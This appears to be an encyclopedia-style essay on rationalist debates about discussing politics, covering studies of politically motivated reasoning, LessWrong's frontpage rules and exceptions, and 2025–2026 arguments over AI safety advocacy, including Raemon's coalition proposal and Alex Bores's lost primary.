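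Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They found no effect of skill when they sorted people by party and ideology, but they found one when they sorted them by prior beliefs about gun control. A prior belief differs from loyalty to a side, since someone with good reasons for a belief is right to double-check a surprising table. Stagnaro and colleagues also sorted people by prior beliefs and didn't find the same pattern, so this version of the claim remains open.

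Some recent work still treats the original result as settled. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), for example, cites the experiment to illustrate how people reason their way to conclusions that suit their identity, and to support the idea that numeracy can make this easier. The evidence now supports the smaller claim that politics makes people somewhat worse at reading data on some topics, and that numeracy neither causes nor cures the problem.

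That helps the case for "hard mode" in one respect. If the original finding had held up, training people to reason better would have made partisans better at defending their own side, and Bensinger's talk of levelling up would have been bad advice. In the larger study, skilled people got more answers right even when they disliked those answers. A bias of nine points also seems to fit "hard mode" better than "mind-killer". Yu and Opfer also found that people were 75% more accurate when they saw the data on number lines instead of in a table, whatever the topic or their politics. People can therefore make a political question easier by presenting it better, much as a player can lower the difficulty of a game.

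The same results also give Alexander some support. Skilled people got more answers right, but across the five topics their political bias was about as large as everyone else's, so people who feel up to the challenge have no reason to think they are immune. The experiments also left out what he feared most, because each participant read a table alone, with no opponent to beat and no friends watching. An argument on a forum may well bring out stronger loyalties.

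Both slogans may be too broad in referring to "politics" as a whole. Kahan and colleagues pointed out that very few factual questions become badges of loyalty, and that Americans don't split into camps over whether antibiotics work. It is also hard to guess which questions will cause trouble. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, which Americans were then fighting over bitterly. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how well they read the tables.

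## LessWrong's rules on politics and the discussion of AI policy

When LessWrong relaunched in 2017, its moderators put the forum's custom about politics into writing. In guidelines for the frontpage, the posts every visitor sees by default, they asked users to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum. One reason was that such issues spread quickly and can crowd out everything else, as Scott Alexander had feared in 2014. The moderators also thought that strong feelings make it harder to reach agreement or improve one's reasoning, and that political threads tend to start from news that few will care about later. They wanted the frontpage to become a lasting archive, preferably on subjects that other people neglect.

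For support, they quoted Yudkowsky's line that politics is "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality". They left out the clause Mogilevsky had objected to, about not discussing politics unless everyone present is already rational. They didn't use Bensinger's phrase, although they listed him as one of nine moderators.

The moderators admitted that it isn't always clear what counts as a hot-button issue, and asked people not to agonise or argue over it. This does little to address Bensinger's worry that people draw the line in favour of the status quo. The moderators also wanted less discussion of the forum itself on the frontpage, so a user who thought the line unfair would have had to object somewhere less visible.

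### How the frontpage rule works

Members may still write about politics, and nearly anything else, on their personal blogs, which are part of the same site but have looser rules. The homepage doesn't show these posts by default. Moderators sometimes also hide the comments on an especially heated post from the homepage's feed of recent discussion. They say they don't oppose such arguments but don't want newcomers to see them first. In *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, they also justified keeping presidential politics out of sight by saying that people who came to a forum for something else may leave if it becomes political, because they are bored or fear for their reputations.

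This system achieves some of what people had wanted from the slogans. A moderator can move a post without anyone having to tell the writer that politics has killed their mind or that they are too low-level for the subject. But the writer loses readers, including some who would have been glad to read the post. One moderator admitted that even many long-standing members didn't know how much the homepage left out.

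The moderators have also disagreed about what the rule is for. In one thread, Raemon moved a post back to its author's personal blog after another moderator had put it on the frontpage. Two members of the team, Oliver Habryka and Ruby Bloom, were leaning towards allowing political posts that were timeless, meaning that the question would still matter in ten years. Raemon liked the principle but thought politics needed its own rule, and pointed to the comments under the post, where newcomers who had found it on the frontpage were making the discussion worse. Habryka, who runs the site, later described a policy between the two positions. He said the forum had discouraged posts about US politics for many years but stopped as politics came to matter more to its members' goals. Such posts still had to be timeless and non-partisan to reach the frontpage.

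In a comment on *Politics is the mind-killer, but maybe we should talk about it anyway*, one user wrote that the forum discourages politics but that "high-status posters can get away with it" if they feel strongly and write well, and thought this was about right. Another replied that good presentation was enough and that status shouldn't matter.

### The exception for COVID posts

The forum's treatment of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wrote updates on the COVID-19 pandemic, tested that claim. Early in 2020 the moderators encouraged posts about the virus, but many readers complained that it had become hard to talk about anything else, and in May the moderators largely stopped putting such posts on the frontpage. In December, with cases rising before the holidays, Habryka announced an exception for Mowshowitz's updates alone. They were popular and came out every week, so the exception was simple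 to apply, and he thought readers needed the information.

The updates were also openly political. Mowshowitz called for abolishing the World Health Organization and ranked the mayor of New York as the second-worst person in some respect. Commenting on Raemon's 2021 post on political examples, one reader asked why these posts could appear on the frontpage when calmer ones about the same disease could not. The reader said that the forum now had one rule for "gold-star club members" and another for everyone else, and that promoting the posts seemed to endorse their political demands. People who valued the updates could have found them on the personal blog.

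A moderator replied that the posts did violate the guidelines and that the team had persuaded Mowshowitz to tone some of them down. Rewriting them in a neutral style would have taken him about ten times as much effort, so if the rules had been strictly enforced, he might have posted nothing. Another moderator accepted that the exception harmed the forum's norms but thought that protecting readers' health justified it.

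That is a reasonable defence of an emergency measure, but it left the moderators to decide which political writing was important enough to excuse, and they already trusted this writer. A commenter defended the posts as not political in the usual left-versus-right way, because the two camps were people who wanted emergency action and people who wanted business as usual. This is the bias Bensinger had warned about, in which readers who share a writer's outlook may not notice the politics in the writing.

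### The reading list and Bensinger's influence

*LessWrong Political Prerequisites*, posted by Raemon in August 2021, lists thirteen posts to read before discussing politics on the forum. Raemon calls politics "a hard subject to discuss rationally" and asks people to be more careful and charitable than usual. He says newcomers drawn by a current dispute should write about other things until they know the forum's habits. The first ten posts are by Yudkowsky, starting with the mind-killer essay. Bensinger's post is eleventh and has the lowest reader score on the list.

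The word "hard" and the post's place on the list show that Raemon knew Bensinger's post and thought it worth reading, but not that it caused the rules. People called politics hard before 2014, and the frontpage system rests on arguments about attention and newcomers that Bensinger hadn't made. By July 2026, eighteen later posts and comments had linked to *Politics is hard mode*, compared with well over a hundred for Yudkowsky's essay. Raemon wrote at least three of the four highest-scoring posts among the eighteen, so one moderator accounts for much of the visible influence.

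Other signs of the post's influence are similarly modest. Rogstad's tag page *Politics* sorts the forum's political posts by relevance. Bensinger's ranks fourth, but it has 67 points, compared with 330 for Yudkowsky's essay. The organiser of a meetup called *political prereqs* borrowed Raemon's introduction and assigned two of Yudkowsky's essays and one of Alexander's, but not Bensinger's. People still use Bensinger's phrase, but alongside the old slogan he proposed replacing.

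### Whether to keep AI safety apart from politics

LessWrong's rule against hot-button issues was easier to keep when few politicians cared about AI. In 2019 one member proposed relaxing it, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected. He wanted to discuss AI and the risk of human extinction without people associating him with other members' political views. He said people would make such associations even if they were unfair. Another member said they had stopped mentioning LessWrong in real life for this reason.

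The member who made the proposal conceded that this might be decisive, but replied that extinction risk is "inherently political" and that the people working on it would eventually come into conflict with other people's politics. If they had avoided politics until then, they would be naive about it when it mattered most. Someone else pointed out that astronomy was not political in Berkeley in 2019 but was in Rome in 1632. A group that can think clearly only about calm subjects will be unprepared if its own subject becomes political.

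Hubinger suggested discussing politics in person, because he thought online arguments about it turn into attempts to persuade. Others suggested learning about it by working for a party or a member of parliament. These are sensible ways to learn how politics works, but the drawback of moving the conversation into private became clear in January 2026. In *What’s a good methodology for “is Trump unusual about executive overreach / institution erosion / corruption?”* (2026), Raemon and another member, Elizabeth, asked for ways to compare presidents, such as counting pardons or defied court orders. Some readers asked why recent posts on the forum assumed that Donald Trump was dangerous. Raemon explained that members had mostly kept politics off LessWrong and discussed it in person and in private chat groups, so they arrived with assumptions they had never defended in public. Raemon also thought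 those circles had been more one-sided than the forum.

One commenter protested at losing a "marvelously politics-free space", then decided after a reply that this had been an overreaction. Another suggested imagining the same legal conflict with the parties reversed, but doubted that anyone could check whether others were doing so honestly on a "hard mode" topic. A third thought that the forum should stay off the subject however bad a president was. The commenter argued that if people may break a norm when their enemies are terrible enough, they have a reason to convince themselves that their enemies are. This is a serious argument for a fixed rule, because people can apply it without judging the politician. But the post's authors also learned of a flaw from the thread that the private conversations had evidently not made clear. After a night's thought, Raemon agreed that the post's framing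 made no sense as a way to engage Trump's active supporters.

### What advocacy does to the advocate

In October 2025, Raemon wrote about how campaigning affects honesty, in a post on motte-and-bailey arguments about AI. In such arguments, people defend a modest claim (the motte) when challenged, then return to a more ambitious one (the bailey) when the challenger leaves. Raemon worried that people might sign a simple statement about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, then find others using their agreement to support much more. The post needed several political examples, and Raemon warned that comments from anyone who seemed not to have read the Prerequisites were more likely than usual to be deleted. Reading the list could therefore work as a condition for commenting, at least on a moderator's own post.

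One commenter argued that campaigners on television could leave a false impression uncorrected, though it would be wrong to state the falsehood outright. They could say that many admired people oppose building superintelligence, and then that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. Viewers might conclude that all those people feared extinction, which some of them didn't, but the commenter thought clearing this up would be a waste of airtime. Raemon wanted campaigners to be open about their further aims, and thought MIRI generally was, for instance in saying that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres.

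MIRI defends bluntness partly on practical grounds. It argues that audiences recognise political manipulation, and that watered-down messages won't win support for measures as drastic as the ones it wants. In another thread, a critic replied that even candid people choose which truths to emphasise. The critic suspected that AI safety advocates talk about halting development because the public can understand the idea, and avoid the harder question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. People can make such a choice without lying, but after years of doing so they may no longer notice it.

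Other members think the forum does too little politics. In April, Kuperman (2026) argued in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that politicians won't pass strict AI laws just because voters come to favour them. He pointed out that most Americans had supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it was still illegal under federal law. He added that AI companies have money to spend against regulation, so supporters of regulation need a movement that can threaten politicians' seats. He ended by promoting a campaign for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to become president.

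One reader asked whom Kuperman was arguing against, and listed posts on the forum that already backed particular candidates or described lobbying. Another doubted the plan, using invented numbers to argue that electing an outsider who already agrees is a worse bet if it has a 1% chance of producing a treaty and persuading likely winners has a 10% chance. Kuperman replied that people can do both, and that politicians won't listen until an electoral campaign shows them that voters care. His examples show that popular policies can stall for decades, but they are weaker evidence that a long-shot presidential campaign would help.

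*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another post from 2026, makes the same case about careers. It reports that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did, and concludes that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. Whether LessWrong is a suitable place for such work is a separate question. A commenter on *Our current big stupid* denied that it had ever been a particularly thoughtful place for policy discussion. Someone replied by naming Alexander, Hanson and Mowshowitz, who are all better known for their own blogs than for threads on the forum.

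### Raemon's proposal for an honest coalition

Raemon's *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (December 2025) set out a way to gain political power while limiting the damage to people's judgement. ("Epistemics" is forum jargon for how people form and check beliefs.) Raemon wanted governments to prevent the building of dangerously powerful AI, but expected that a careless campaign would not achieve this even if it won. The resulting regulator might be full of officials trading favours, or its experts might be honest but restrict the wrong things.

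One heading in the post reads "Politics is the Mind Killer / Hard Mode" and links to both essays. Raemon treats the phrases as one warning and adds that politics is even harder for people who are trying to win something, not just talking. Later, Raemon uses only Bensinger's phrase to tell people who run political organisations that, besides avoiding lies, they must watch how incentives are changing their group. Bensinger had hoped the phrase would encourage people to improve. Raemon is less hopeful and says that people without good enough judgement often can't fix this by trying harder. Raemon thinks they should find someone else to take charge or first learn from other projects.

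Raemon sees the main danger as a "mutual reputation alliance", in which people in politics recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. A donor who wants to know whether a candidate keeps promises has to ask people who have worked with the candidate, and many of them belong to the alliance. They may be willing to talk only if nobody can trace the information to them. The donor then has to protect the secret too, so people outside the alliance also end up keeping quiet. Some people also stay quiet because powerful people can take revenge or sue for libel.

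This differs from Yudkowsky's explanation, in which partisans defend bad arguments because they feel loyal to a side. A calm person with no such loyalty could still suppress criticism to protect a source or avoid a lawsuit, and learning to notice one's own anger would not help.

Raemon proposes that some people rally support and others check candidates. Rallying often requires what Raemon calls a more "Mindkiller-y" state of mind, and few people are good at both jobs. The checkers, or watchdogs, would investigate candidates privately while a campaign was still keeping quiet, then publish their findings so that others could judge their work. They would separate what they had observed from what they inferred, and would also watch the coalition itself. Raemon wanted them to work as individuals, because people in an organisation feel pressure to protect their colleagues' reputations. People could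 also bet in public prediction markets on whether candidates would keep their promises.

Raemon had donated $7,000 to Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress, and used him as an example. A few years earlier Raemon had given money to another candidate, Carrick Flynn, and felt uneasy, because the reasoning had amounted to supporting Flynn for being an effective altruist. Bores, by contrast, had got the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, through the state legislature. Raemon didn't trust Bores's supporters to have noticed if he had a bad character, but thought a politician who had acted on his stated principles was a better choice than one who had only voiced them.

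A commenter asked who would watch the watchdogs, and argued that no system of checks works unless people share certain values. Raemon replied that readers could spot-check the published reports, which only had to be good enough to make more donations worthwhile. But the reports would appear after the quiet period, so early donors would still have to give their money on private trust. Another commenter doubted that politicians suffer much for breaking public promises, and Raemon was unsure how strong a signal such promises were.

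Raemon, speaking personally and not for the site's team, wanted LessWrong to be used for evaluation, not campaigning. Members could argue that a candidate or project would have good or bad effects, and could discuss the forum's norms. Raemon was wary of posts that try to change what is socially acceptable to think, and gave the example of a statement of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The site allows such posts but keeps them off the frontpage. Evaluation and campaigning are hard to separate in practice, because a convincing evaluation of a candidate can also raise money, and outsiders may then associate the forum with the candidate, as Hubinger had feared.

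### The Bores campaign and the 2026 elections

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who led 39% to 35% with 85% of votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Much of the money in the race came from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, a network that favours AI regulation, spent about $13 million supporting Bores, according to the news site NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Leading the Future, a network that prefers light regulation and has donors from the AI industry, spent about $8 million against him.

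Supporters of regulation therefore outspent that opponent and still lost, although a group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher. The state's governor and the retiring congressman supported Lasher too, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI laws. It is even weaker evidence about Raemon's method, which was meant to find candidates who would keep their word in office.

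The fight over AI extended well beyond one district. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that tech companies had spent tens of millions of dollars on that year's midterm races. According to NOTUS, Leading the Future alone had spent about $24 million by the primary and reportedly had another $50 million available. NOTUS added that polls showed voters' views of AI growing more negative, but that it was unclear whether this would become a broader electoral movement.
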